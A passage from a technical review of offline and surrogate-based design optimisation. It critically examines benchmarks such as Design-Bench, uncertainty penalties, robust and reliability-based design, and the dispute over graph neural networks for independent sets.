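If true performance is flat but the surrogate's slope is wrong by the same small amount in each of 60 inputs, a gradient step raises the prediction about 7.7 (√60) times as much as a random step of the same length typically changes it. After many gradient steps, the design may be far from the training data, where the surrogate is poorly constrained.

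Attackers use the same calculation to produce adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a network misclassifies them. To find the alteration, they follow the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels. Trabucco and colleagues draw this parallel, and Kim and colleagues call the equivalent failure in design "objective hacking".

Keeping the search close to the data limits the surrogate's errors, but also how much the design can improve. Trabucco and colleagues use the function −*x*² − *y*², which is highest at (0, 0), to show what searching further away can gain. The data may contain some designs with a good *x* and others with a good *y*, but none with both. If the surrogate learns the effects of *x* and *y* separately, the search can find a design that combines them, but only if the real objective separates in a similar way.

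### The Design-Bench tasks

Design-Bench contains eight tasks. Each method receives a fixed dataset, which usually leaves out the best known designs, and proposes 128 new designs. An evaluator scores them, and the main result is the best score among the 128, averaged over eight runs. Scores are scaled so that the worst design in the full dataset gets 0 and the best gets 1, so a new design can score above 1.

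| Task | Evaluator | Best in the data | Gradient ascent, one network | Mean of five networks | Minimum of five networks | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 8 letters | Measured values | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.973 |
| DNA, 10 letters | Measured values | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0.730 |
| Drug molecule | Random forest | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.652 | 0.653 | 0.633 |
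| Network architecture | Training the network | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.459 |
| Superconductor | Random forest | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.499 | 0.506 | 0.439 |
| Ant robot's body | Simulation | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.445 | 0.479 | 0.944 |
| D'Kitty robot's body | Simulation | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.949 |
| Hopper robot's controller | Simulation | 1.0 | 1.035 | 1.586 | 1.391 | 2.056 |

Gradient ascent started from the 128 best designs in the data and took 200 steps. On the Ant robot, the best starting design scored 0.565, but the best final one scored 0.293. The search made the robots slower, although the surrogate predicted they would be faster. On the eight-letter DNA task, the search more than doubled the best score. That dataset covers about half of all possible sequences, so the search had little room to move away from known ones.

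The main result is lenient because one good design among 128 counts as a success. This standard suits a laboratory that can test 128 DNA sequences, but not a company that will build one wing. The scores also do not compare predicted with true performance, so they do not measure how much the surrogate's predictions overestimated the performance of the designs each search found.

Gradient ascent was sensitive to input scaling and the number of steps. Design-Bench's rules forbid using the evaluator to choose these settings, since an engineer who cannot run new tests could not check them that way either. Trabucco and colleagues leave how to choose them offline to future work.

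The published results should also be read with some care. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method from outside this field, had the highest average on the Ant robot, 1.214, but its standard deviation between runs was 0.732. Three of the eight results for model inversion networks are identical to those for the mean of five networks, including the standard deviations, which looks like a copying error.

### Conservative objective models

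The last column of the table shows a method that trains the surrogate to be pessimistic about designs the search is likely to reach. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. Their training objective is

$$\min_{\hat f}\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat f(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\hat f(x)\big]\Big)$$

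The first term is the ordinary error on the data *D*. For the second, the software takes designs from the data and moves them a number of gradient steps uphill to form the set *μ*. If the surrogate predicts an average of 0.9 for the designs in *μ* and 0.5 for the data, the penalty is 0.4*α*. Training lowers the predictions where the search would go and raises them on the data, where the error term keeps them near the measured values.

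The method does not estimate uncertainty. It penalises high predictions outside the data whether or not they are correct, so any benefit comes from caution. On Design-Bench, it was the only method in the table to beat the best design in the data on all eight tasks, although its lead on network architectures was well within the variation between runs. Caution may have lowered its score on superconductors, where it reached 0.439 against 0.518 for plain gradient ascent. The same four researchers developed the method and the test suite, so the result is not independent confirmation.

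### Subtracting the error bar

Another remedy is to search for the best pessimistic prediction instead of the best prediction:

$$\max_x\;\hat f(x)-w\,\sigma(x)$$

Here *σ* is the surrogate's predicted standard deviation and *w* sets the degree of caution. To minimise a quantity such as drag, the search adds the error bar instead of subtracting it. If *σ* is the same for every design, the penalty doesn't change their ranking. It improves the choice only if *σ* is larger where the surrogate is more likely to be too optimistic. Doubling every error bar to calibrate the uncertainty estimates has the same effect on the search as doubling *w*.

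Taking the lowest prediction from five networks is a rough version of this, since the smallest of five normal draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean. Using the lowest prediction raised the score from 0.293 to 0.479 on the Ant robot and from 0.307 to 0.653 on drug molecules. But using the mean of the five networks, with no penalty for disagreement, did about as well on every task. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from averaging out the errors of individual networks, not from avoiding uncertain designs.

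Yang and colleagues minimised a calibrated upper bound on drag:

$$\mu(x)+\kappa\,\frac{t}{\sqrt{N}}\,\sigma(x)$$

The mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* come from *N* = 16 random passes through the network, *t* is a constant from Student's distribution, and *κ* is the calibration factor. Without *κ*, the formula would be the usual confidence limit for an average, which tightens as the network makes more passes, however wrong the network is. *κ* corrects for this on the training data, and in effect sets *w*.

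Searching on the bound gave better designs than the plain search for RAE2822 and for both thinner versions of that aerofoil. For the thinnest, the plain search predicted a saving of 22.6 drag counts and CFD confirmed 12.7. With the bound, the search predicted 33.2 and CFD confirmed 26.9. For the other thinner version, the confirmed savings were 16.0 counts without the bound and 22.7 with it. The team also simulated every design in the final populations. On average, the best designs found with the bound achieved 93.2% of the saving from a search that used simulations throughout.

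These are averages of five runs that varied widely. If the published margins are standard errors, as the paper labels them, the gain for each aerofoil is only 0.9 to 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, although all three gains are in the same direction.

The study does not show whether calibrated error bars or simple caution produced the gain. For RAE2822, the error bars were informative: they were wider for the plain search's final designs, which had larger errors. But they were most accurate for the middle aerofoil, where the team describes the improvement as marginal, and less well calibrated for the thinnest, where the confirmed saving more than doubled. The two searches also used different networks. The team did not run a search on the probabilistic network's mean alone, which would have isolated the effect of its error bars, or one with a penalty based only on distance from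 the data, which would have tested simple caution.

A second problem was to raise both cruise efficiency and the lift at which buffet (shaking caused by unsteady airflow) begins. Over six starting aerofoils, the bound reduced the average prediction error in the final populations by 32.8%. The team then picked one design from each search. In four cases, the design from the cautious search was better on both objectives. In the last case, it raised the buffet limit by 20.1%, against 28.8% for the plain search, but improved efficiency much more than the plain search did.

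### Violations of physical laws as an error bar

In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026) test a surrogate's predictions against physics. They design frequency-selective surfaces, which are patterned metal sheets that let some radio frequencies through and block others. Each pattern repeats a tile of 18 by 18 pixels. Because the tile is symmetric, only 45 pixels can be chosen independently, which allows about 35 trillion designs. The team spent about two months simulating 10,000 random designs to train a neural network.

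The network predicts how much of the wave the surface transmits (*T*) and reflects (*R*) between 20 and 30 GHz. Both are complex numbers, and for these surfaces they must satisfy 1 + *R* = *T*. The uncertainty measure is the size of the violation:

$$\sigma_{\text{phys}}=|\mathrm{Re}(T)-\mathrm{Re}(R)-1|+|\mathrm{Im}(T)-\mathrm{Im}(R)|$$

If the network predicts *T* = 0.30 + 0.10i and *R* = −0.66 + 0.13i, the violation is 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07. The measure needs only one network and no simulation. On 1,000 test designs, its rank correlation with the actual errors was between 0.53 and 0.75, about the same as for the disagreement between ten networks. However, a prediction can satisfy the equation exactly and still be wrong. If the true values are *T* = 0.1 and *R* = −0.9, a prediction of *T* = 0.5 and *R* = −0.5 has a violation of zero.

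The team used a particle swarm optimiser, which moves a group of candidate designs towards good designs found earlier. They tested it on two targets, one that passed a band of frequencies and one that blocked a band. They ran each version 100 times and counted a run as successful if the solver confirmed a design whose transmission deviated from the target by less than 0.1 on average.

| Search method | Successful runs, blocking a band | Successful runs, passing a band | Time per run |
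|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, with attraction to the group's best design | 10% | 0% | 35 s |
| Surrogate, without that attraction | 28% | 99% | 36 s |
| Guided by ensemble uncertainty | 24% | 99% | 390 s |
| Guided by physics uncertainty | 23% | 96% | 108 s |
| Ensemble uncertainty, with solver runs during the search | 52% | 100% | 444 s |
| Physics uncertainty, with solver runs during the search | 45% | 100% | 158 s |
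| Solver for every candidate | 79% | 100% | 1,419 s |

The success rate for passing a band rose from 0% to 99%, reported without an error bar. In the standard swarm, one design that wrongly looks promising can attract the whole group and remain its best for the rest of the run. Removing that attraction prevented this, but it may also have given the revised version more chances to succeed, because the solver checked the most promising current design from each of the 30 rounds, while the standard swarm could submit the same design repeatedly.

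When the goal was to block a band, guiding the surrogate search by uncertainty alone worked no better than searching without that guidance. Success rose to 45% or 52% only after the team ran the solver on one design per round and used the results to steer the search. This search is no longer offline because it uses the solver. The team also did not test solver feedback without uncertainty guidance. According to the abstract, physics-informed uncertainty raised success to "over 50%", but on this target only the ensemble version exceeded 50%.

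It is also unclear whether the search sought or avoided uncertain designs. In the text, the search is attracted to the highest uncertainty, but the printed algorithm keeps the design with the lower value.

### Correcting for the shift that the search causes

Instead of penalising unfamiliar designs, an engineer can give more weight to the data that most resemble them. One method in Design-Bench, autofocusing, retrains the surrogate as the search moves:

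$$\hat f_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\hat f}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i}\frac{p_t(x_i)}{p_0(x_i)}\big(\hat f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2$$

Here *p*₀ is the distribution of designs in the data and *p*ₜ is the distribution the search now samples from. On Design-Bench, the method scored lower with this correction than without it on six of the eight tasks, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The correction probably suffers from a small effective sample size, because few past designs resemble those the search now samples.

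Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design*, use similar weights to correct prediction intervals. Weighted conformal prediction assumes that the new inputs do not depend on the calibration data. In a design search they may, because the data determine the surrogate and the surrogate determines the designs. Their weight for case *i* is

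$$w_i\propto\frac{\tilde p(x_i;\,Z_{-i})}{p(x_i)}$$

where *p* is the density of designs in the data and *p̃*(·; *Z*₋ᵢ) is the density with which the search would propose designs if case *i* were left out of its training data. In general this requires retraining the surrogate for every case left out and for every trial value of the new outcome. If the engineer keeps the calibration cases out of training, the search does not depend on them and the ordinary weights are enough.

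The correction can fail to give a useful interval for a design predicted to be much better than any in the calibration set. Suppose the search samples designs in proportion to *p*(*x*)exp(2*f̂*(*x*)), which favours high predictions and makes the weights proportional to exp(2*f̂*). Of 99 calibration designs, 90 have a prediction of 0 and nine have a prediction of 1, so their weights add up to 90 + 9 × 7.39, or about 156.5. A 95% interval is finite only if the new design's weight is at most a nineteenth of that total, about 8.2. A new design with a prediction of 1 has a weight of 7.39 and gets a finite interval, but one with a prediction of 2 has a weight of 54.6 and gets an infinite interval.

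The guarantee also requires known densities. A laboratory that samples protein sequences at random from a specified distribution knows them, but gradient ascent on an aerofoil does not provide them. The guarantee applies only to a design drawn at random from the search's distribution. If the engineer draws 128 designs and keeps the one with the highest prediction, that design is again subject to the optimiser's curse.

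### Evaluators that are surrogates themselves

Two Design-Bench tasks, one on superconductors and one on drug molecules, use random forests as evaluators, so their scores are predictions. The superconductor forest ranked held-back materials well, with a correlation of 0.92, but those materials came from the same dataset. A random forest cannot predict a value above the highest one in its training data, so it would underestimate any superconductor that exceeded that value. Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge that such evaluators may be inaccurate and accept this to avoid physical experiments.

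In *Overconfident Oracles*, Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) tested the learned evaluators used for two related tasks, designing a fluorescent protein and designing a stretch of DNA that affects protein production. Design-Bench provides code for both evaluators, though neither task is among its main eight. The code does not fix the random seed, so each research team that trains an evaluator gets a slightly different one.

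Surana and colleagues trained each evaluator with five seeds and used it to rank 12 design methods. On the protein task, three different methods came first, depending on the seed. Changing the evaluator's architecture had a larger effect, with one method ranking first under one architecture and tenth under the other two.

On the DNA task, BootGen won under all five seeds, but fewer than 30% of its sequences passed basic checks of biological plausibility, such as whether they contained a normal mix of the four bases. The evaluator also predicted scores of 0.78 and 0.86 for sequences of a single repeated base, although the highest measured score in the dataset was 0.73. Nobody measured those sequences in the study, so the predicted scores are implausible but not proven wrong.

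As a direct check, the team trained a similar evaluator on 1% of the eight-letter DNA sequences, whose true values are all known. Its errors were large for the best and worst sequences. A design method can therefore score well by finding designs whose values its own surrogate and the evaluator both overestimate.

*Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) still tests its new method on the same protein and DNA tasks with learned evaluators, which it describes as proxies for true performance.

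### Progress since 2022

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, argue that surrogates have been trained for the wrong goal. A search needs a surrogate that ranks the best designs above the others, and accurate values elsewhere do not help. They therefore train the surrogate on pairs of designs and penalise it for ranking them wrongly. Most pairs contain one design from the top fifth of the data and one from the rest.

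They compared their method with six others published since 2024 on five Design-Bench tasks. Theirs had the best average rank, but scores have changed little since 2022. Compared with the methods in the table above, the best recent score is higher on three tasks, by at most 0.018, and lower on two. On the superconductor task, the best recent score is 0.514, against 0.518 for plain gradient ascent in 2022. Both studies give the same scores for the best designs in the data, so the comparison seems fair. On the eight-letter DNA task, scores had almost no room to improve.

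Lyu and colleagues also derive a limit on the ranking error, roughly

$$\text{ranking error}\le\text{training error}+\text{sampling terms}+L\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{dist}(x,\text{data})]+C\big)$$

The expectation is over nearly optimal designs *x*. *L* measures how sharply the ranking loss can change between neighbouring designs, and *C* covers other differences between the training pairs and the pairs that matter. The guarantee weakens as the best designs get further from the data. Lyu and colleagues conclude that in some cases no offline method can avoid overoptimistic predictions. The formula does not prove this, because an upper bound on the error can be large while the error itself is small. In their experiment on the Branin function, the ranking error rose with distance from the data for all three training methods they compared, which is consistent with the claim. For high-risk uses,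 they suggest methods that can decline to recommend a design, but leave these to future work.

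## Designs that must tolerate variation and rarely fail

Most of the searches so far scored each design at its exact dimensions. Robust design also considers how a design performs when its dimensions or operating conditions vary. Ullah (2023), in *Model-Assisted Robust Optimization for Continuous Black-Box Problems*, traces robust design to the Japanese engineer Taguchi, whose methods from the 1950s and 1960s became popular abroad in the 1980s. Taguchi separated the settings a designer can control from the "noise" they cannot, and looked for settings at which the noise had little effect. A surrogate used for this must accurately predict how performance changes around a design, as well as performance at the design itself.

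### Criteria for a design that varies

Let *f*(*x*) be the cost of a design *x* and *δ* the deviation from it. Worst-case robustness minimises the highest cost within a range of deviations. Average-case robustness minimises the expected cost, and mean-variance robustness adds a penalty for spread, for instance one standard deviation:

$$\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}f(x+\delta),\qquad \mathbb{E}[f(x+\delta)],\qquad \mathbb{E}[f(x+\delta)]+\mathrm{SD}[f(x+\delta)]$$

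Reliability-based design keeps an ordinary objective, such as weight, but accepts only designs whose probability of failure is below a limit. The worst-case criterion requires only a range for the deviations, while the other criteria require a probability distribution, which engineers often have to guess.

Suppose the deviation *d* is equally likely to take any value between −0.2 and 0.2. Design A costs 1 + 100*d*² and design B costs 1.5 + 5*d*². The average of *d*² is 0.2²/3, or about 0.0133, and its standard deviation is about 0.0119. A surrogate predicts B correctly but estimates A's coefficient of *d*² as 25 instead of 100.

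| Criterion (lower is better) | Design A | Design B | Design A on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost with no deviation | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Average cost | 2.33 | 1.57 | 1.33 |
| Average plus one standard deviation | 3.53 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Worst case | 5.00 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| Probability that the cost exceeds 3 | 29% | 0% | 0% |

Design A is better than design B only if nothing varies. The surrogate is exact at *d* = 0, so a check at the nominal dimensions would find no error, yet it wrongly ranks A first on average. It still ranks B first by worst case, and it rates the two almost equal by average plus standard deviation. If a cost above 3 counts as failure, a 1% limit on failures should exclude A, but A passes when the surrogate is used.

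### Six kinds of surrogate on six test problems

In *An Empirical Comparison of Meta-Modeling Techniques for Robust Design Optimization*, Ullah, Wang and colleagues from Leiden University and the Honda Research Institute Europe tested which surrogates suit such criteria. They compared Gaussian processes (which they call Kriging), support vector machines, second-order polynomials, random forests, nearest neighbours (which predict from the most similar known designs) and radial basis function networks (which add up bell-shaped curves).

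The six problems used four standard test functions: Branin with two inputs, Sphere with five, Rastrigin with ten, and Ackley with two, five and ten. Only the Ackley results therefore isolate the effect of the number of inputs. The team set the variation at 5%, 10% or 20% of each input's range and used two criteria, the worst case and the average plus one standard deviation, which makes 36 cases. The training sets had between 5 and 50 designs per input.

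Support vector machines had the lowest average error in 13 or 14 of the 36 cases (two of the published tables differ on one case), Gaussian processes in 11, polynomials in nine and nearest neighbours in the remaining two or three. The lead over the runner-up was statistically significant in 18 cases. The problem made a large difference to accuracy, while the criterion and the amount of variation made little. Gaussian processes had the lowest average error in every case on Sphere and in none on Ackley or Rastrigin.

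The team then ran a local optimiser 100 times on the original function and on each surrogate, which had been trained on 50 designs per input. The table shows the optimum found most often for the average-plus-spread criterion at 5% variation.

| Problem | Original function | Gaussian process | Support vector machine | Polynomial | Lowest average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley, 2 inputs | 5 | 10 | 22 | 5 | Support vector machine |
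| Branin, 2 inputs | 1 | 1 | 3 | 12 | Gaussian process |
| Ackley, 5 inputs | 5 | 19 | 12 | 22 | Support vector machine |
| Sphere, 5 inputs | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Gaussian process |
| Ackley, 10 inputs | 5 | 20 | 8 | 5 | Polynomial |
| Rastrigin, 10 inputs | 946 | 1,020 | 1,034 | 961 | Polynomial |

The most accurate surrogate often led to a poor optimum. On the Ackley function with two inputs, the support vector machine had the lowest average error, but its optimum was 22, compared with 5 on the original function. Ackley has a narrow funnel in a wide, bumpy plain, so a surrogate that fits the plain but misses the funnel can have a small average error and still be useless for finding the minimum.

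Ullah and colleagues conclude that Gaussian processes, support vector machines and polynomials find optimal or nearly optimal values in most cases. They also report that in 12 of the 36 cases, optimising at least one surrogate gave a better result than optimising the original function. This can happen because a local optimiser can get stuck on the original function, but some of the values are better than any design can achieve. For Ackley with ten inputs and 5% variation, two surrogates gave a worst case of 8. Every design's range of deviations includes a point at least 3.28 from the centre in every input, where the standard Ackley function is at least 20(1 − *e*^(−0.2 × 3.28)), or about 9.6. The reported 8 is therefore probably an overoptimistic prediction.

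The reference values are also inconsistent. Widening the range of deviations can never improve the worst case, yet with five inputs the original function's best achievable worst-case value was 16 at 5% variation, 14 at 10% and 16 at 20%.

The team found that making the training set size proportional to the number of inputs generally gave good accuracy, but it tested only proportional sizes. On the Ackley function, these sizes did not reliably lead to a good optimum. As the number of inputs increased, the Gaussian process's optimum worsened from 10 to 19 and then 20, while the polynomial's went from 5 to 22 and back to 5.

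Ullah's thesis extends this work. It found that the number of inputs and the budget strongly affected the results of searches that add simulations as they go. Compressing many inputs into a few made large problems manageable, with some loss of performance. Among five robustness criteria, the worst case did well on computing time, which makes it convenient but doesn't show that it produces better designs.

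The last test was an engineering problem involving car hoods. Gaussian processes and ensembles such as random forests modelled the objective best. Random forests had not been the most accurate surrogate in any of the 36 earlier cases, so the ranking on test functions poorly predicted the ranking on the engineering problem. Among the criteria for choosing the next simulation, the moment-generating function of improvement, a relative of expected improvement, did well on both the test functions and the hoods, while expected improvement itself stood out only on the test functions.

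### One surrogate for the design and its variation

In the 36-case comparison, the surrogates learned the robust value directly, so each training value needed its own search for the worst case or its own average over deviations. This takes almost no time with a formula. With a slow simulator, if each value took 100 runs, the 500 training designs for a ten-input problem would take 50,000 runs.

*Efficient Robust Optimization via an Adaptive Mono-Level Gaussian Process Surrogate* describes how to avoid most of these runs. A team at the Technical University of Braunschweig fits a single Gaussian process to designs and uncertain conditions together, so each simulation also informs the estimates for neighbouring designs. The software draws thousands of possible functions from the Gaussian process and calculates the 95% quantile of performance for each. The average of these quantiles is the estimate,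 and their spread is its epistemic uncertainty. The software then uses expected improvement to select a design and simulates it under a few conditions, including those where the surrogate is most likely to be wrong about whether the result is above or below the quantile.

On three test functions with up to nine inputs, the method needed 70% to 77% fewer simulations than an existing method that builds a separate surrogate of the variation at each design. Part of the saving may come from the team's settings, which made the existing method refine every quantile until it changed by less than 0.1%. The team also optimised a steel bracket under a load of varying size and direction. With about 300 simulations, the estimated quantile came within 0.7% of a reference solution that had taken about 100,000. The reference was a brute-force search meant to find the right answer, so the comparison with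 the existing method is a fairer measure of progress.

The bracket also shows why the objective should include variation. A design optimised for the nominal load had high stresses in its diagonal part when the load varied, but the robust design did not.

The method was less reliable when the uncertain conditions had strongly nonlinear effects. On the hardest test, five of ten runs ended in a local minimum, though a larger initial sample reduced the typical error. EGO's final value comes from a real simulation. This method reports a quantile, which summarises many simulations and is estimated by a surrogate, so its result needs more checking.

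### How surrogate error changes a failure probability

Reliability-based design depends on rare events, and small surrogate errors can change their probability a great deal. Let *Y* be a part's safety margin, so that the part fails when *Y* is below zero. Tootchi and Du (2025), in *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates*, write the margin predicted by a Gaussian process as

$$Y=\mu(X)+U\,\sigma(X)$$

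*X* represents the real variation in loads, materials and dimensions (aleatoric uncertainty). *U* is a standard normal variable that represents the surrogate's error (epistemic uncertainty), and *σ* is the width of the error bar.

Tootchi and Du first fix *U* at a value *u* and calculate the probability of failure *w*(*u*) from the variation in *X* alone. The simplest way is the first-order reliability method. It rescales the inputs to standard normal variables, finds the point on the failure boundary nearest the average, and treats the boundary as flat there. If that point is at a distance *β*, the probability of failure is Φ(−*β*). They then average over the surrogate's error:

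$$p_{\text{fail}}\approx\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i\,w(u_i)$$

Gauss–Hermite quadrature supplies the values *u*ᵢ and weights *c*ᵢ, which give an accurate average of a smooth function from a few points, usually 5 to 20.

In a hypothetical case, the predicted margin varies normally with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 everywhere. Without the surrogate's error, the probability of failure is Φ(−3), or 0.135%. A three-point rule sets the error at *u* = −1.73, 0 and 1.73 standard deviations, with weights of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The failure probabilities at those points are 1.64%, 0.135% and 0.006%, and their weighted average is 0.36%. The error makes failure 2.7 times as probable, even though it is equally likely to raise or lower the margin, because lowering the margin adds far more to the failure probability than raising it removes.

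Tootchi and Du tested the method on a simple formula, a gearbox shaft and a bracket. The table gives failures per 10,000. The last column is the standard deviation of *w*(*U*) divided by its mean, which measures how much the surrogate's error affects the answer.

| Test | Original model | Surrogate, by random sampling | Surrogate, by Gauss–Hermite | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, three training points | 40 | 8.5 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
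| Formula, more training points | 40 | 51 | 51 | 0.12 |
| Shaft, 200 training points | 10.2 | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.30 |
| Bracket, ten simulations | Not calculated | 15.5 | 15.6 | 3.9 |

With three training points, the quadrature's estimate was within 1.3% of the one from random sampling on the same surrogate, while applying the first-order method directly to *X* and *U* together was 28% off. But the true probability of failure was nearly five times as high as the estimate. The method averages accurately over the errors that the Gaussian process predicts, but those predictions were poor here. Tootchi and Du acknowledge that this surrogate is risky to use, though in their conclusion they promise robust estimates "even in data-scarce regimes".

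The relative spread was a better warning. It was high with three training points and low with more, and Tootchi and Du suggest wider safety margins when it is large. For the bracket, the standard deviation was almost four times the estimate, and they did not check the estimate against the original model because that would have taken too much computing. The spread is also an upper limit, because using one value of *U* for all inputs treats the surrogate as too optimistic everywhere or too pessimistic everywhere. This leaves the average probability unchanged but exaggerates the spread if errors at distant inputs are unrelated.

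### Learned parts inside a simulation

Simulations can themselves contain approximations. A simulated contact centre may use a fitted distribution for call arrivals and a trained network in place of the real routing software. Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Submodel Uncertainty in Stochastic Simulation Models and Digital Twins*, call these parts submodels. An ordinary confidence interval for the simulation's average output reflects only the random variation between runs, not the errors in the submodels.

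Their remedy is to repeatedly resample the data behind each submodel, refit the submodels and rerun the simulation. The range of the resulting averages gives an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in the submodels. They tested this on a simulation that adds two functions of two random inputs and has a known mean of 49.13. They estimated both functions and both input distributions from 50 observations. Over 100 repetitions, the intervals contained the true mean this often:

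| Uncertainty included | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs | 61% | 20.5 |
| The same, plus the input distributions | 82% | 36.1 |
| The same, plus the two functions | 87% | 38.6 |

Most of the gain came from the input distributions, which simulation specialists already study. The last step, from 82% to 87%, is only slightly larger than the random error of 100 repetitions. Bias may be one reason the fullest intervals still missed. Estimating one of the functions, which includes a seventh power, shifted the simulation's average output, and refitting the same kind of model to resampled data does not necessarily remove such a shift.

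A contact-centre simulation had the same problem. Its waiting times were too short on average under both statistical approaches that Ghasemloo and colleagues tried. The method also estimates which submodel contributes most to the uncertainty, so that engineers know where to collect more data. It identified the arrival and service times of the second group of callers under one approach and the routing network under the other, so the advice depends on how the engineer models the parts.

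### A "robustness theorem" at 99% confidence

Queiroz, Rebello and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Scientific Machine Learning for Optimization*, propose a test for searches on neural surrogates and present it as a theorem that guarantees robustness. They use "robust" to mean that the surrogate's predictions were accurate during the search, not that the design tolerates variation.

They start from a fair complaint. Engineers often publish a surrogate's optimum without comparing it with the original model, or check only a few final designs. Their method uses a particle swarm, which evaluates many candidates on the surrogate, and keeps the full history. The engineer draws a random sample from that history, evaluates it with the original model *f*, and adds up the differences from the surrogate *h*:

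$$R_b=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-h(x_i)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

These differences are signed, so they can cancel. Suppose the sample has 100 designs and the aim is to minimise cost. If the ten most promising designs each cost 9 more than predicted and the other 90 each cost 1 less, the total is 90 − 90 = 0. The surrogate passes although it is badly wrong about every design the engineer might build. As printed, the test also accepts any negative total, however large.

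Queiroz and colleagues derive the test from the universal approximation theorem, which states that some neural network can approximate any continuous function to any chosen accuracy. The theorem does not show that training has found that network. It also limits the largest error over all inputs, whereas errors that total zero show only that the average error is zero. The derivation sets the slope of a likelihood to zero, but this condition shows only that adding a constant to every prediction would not improve the fit. The derivation also assumes that errors are normally distributed and that successive points are uncorrelated. The second assumption is doubtful for a swarm, which produces each candidate from earlier ones.

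The 99% comes from the formula for the sample size:

$$n=\frac{Z^2\,\sigma(1-\sigma)}{E^2}$$

This is the usual formula for estimating a share, such as the share of voters who support a candidate. For 99% confidence, *Z* is 2.576, and with *σ* = 0.5 and *E* = 0.05 the sample size is 664. The 99% confidence is that the sample share lies within five percentage points of the share in the whole history, not that the surrogate is accurate or the optimum is correct.

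Sampling the search's own candidates is still useful because it tests the surrogate on designs the search reached. Absolute errors would make the test more informative. If none of 664 randomly sampled candidates had an error above a set tolerance, the engineer could be 99% confident that fewer than 0.7% of all candidates in the history exceeded it. In a history of 50,000 candidates, that still allows about 350 bad predictions, and the optimiser's curse makes the winning design more likely than most to be one of them, so the engineer would also need to run the original model on the final designs. Even then, the engineer could miss a good design that the surrogate wrongly scored as poor, because it may never have entered the swarm and so would not appear in any sample of the history.

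## Learned and nature-inspired optimisers under harder tests

Most of the failed searches described so far failed because the surrogate's predictions were wrong, but an optimiser can also find poor solutions when it evaluates every candidate exactly. This section covers two kinds of optimiser whose published results looked better than they were: neural networks that learn to solve optimisation problems, and search rules modelled on animal behaviour and other natural processes.

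### The independent-set dispute

A graph is a set of nodes, with edges joining some pairs of them. An independent set is a group of nodes with no edge between any two, and the maximum independent set problem is to find the largest such group. If the nodes are radio transmitters and the edges join those that interfere with each other, the transmitters in an independent set can all share a frequency. The problem is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time.

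Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2021), in *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks*, applied a neural network to this and related problems. The three work at Amazon. Their network gives each node *i* a number *p*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and training minimises

$$L=-\sum_i p_i+P\sum_{(i,j)\in E}p_i\,p_j$$

where *E* is the set of edges and *P* is 2. The first term rewards choosing nodes, and the second penalises choosing both ends of an edge. In a chain of three nodes, choosing the two ends gives −2, while choosing all three gives −3 + 2 × 2 = 1.

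A graph neural network calculates each node's output from its own features and those of its neighbours. This one has two layers, so each output depends only on nodes within two edges. It trains from scratch on each graph and needs no solved examples. The software then rounds each *p*ᵢ to 0 or 1 and, if both ends of an edge are still chosen, drops one.

The team tested the method on random graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours, *d*. On graphs of 10,000 to a million nodes, the network chose about 41.6% of the nodes when *d* was 3 and 33.8% when *d* was 5. The best theoretical upper bounds are 45.5% and 38.4%, so the network reached about 0.91 and 0.88 of them. The team compared the network with one older algorithm, on graphs of a few hundred nodes, and the network did as well or better. They concluded that their optimiser "performs on par or outperforms existing solvers"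 and can handle problems with millions of variables.

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, tried a much simpler method. Their greedy algorithm adds the node with the fewest remaining neighbours to the set, deletes that node and its neighbours, and repeats until no nodes are left. In a chain of five nodes, it starts at one end, deletes the adjacent node, and eventually selects the first, third and fifth nodes, the best possible answer. If it had started with the second node, it would have selected only two.

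When *d* was 5, the greedy sets were 6% larger than the network's. On a million nodes, the greedy algorithm, run on a laptop, was also more than 10,000 times faster. The time comparison is rough, because Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi took the network's times from the original paper, and those included a slow check for chosen neighbours. Other standard methods did better still. The table gives set sizes as a fraction of the upper bound.

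| Method | *d* = 3 | *d* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Greedy algorithm | About 0.95 | About 0.93 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| Belief propagation with reinforcement | 0.987 | 0.981 |
| Optimum, as estimated by statistical physics | 0.990 | 0.987 |

Because standard methods come so close to the estimated optimum, Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi argue that these graphs are too easy to be a useful test. They recommend graphs with *d* above 16, where large independent sets are thought to form separate clusters that are hard for a search to move between.

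### A second comparison, on Max-Cut

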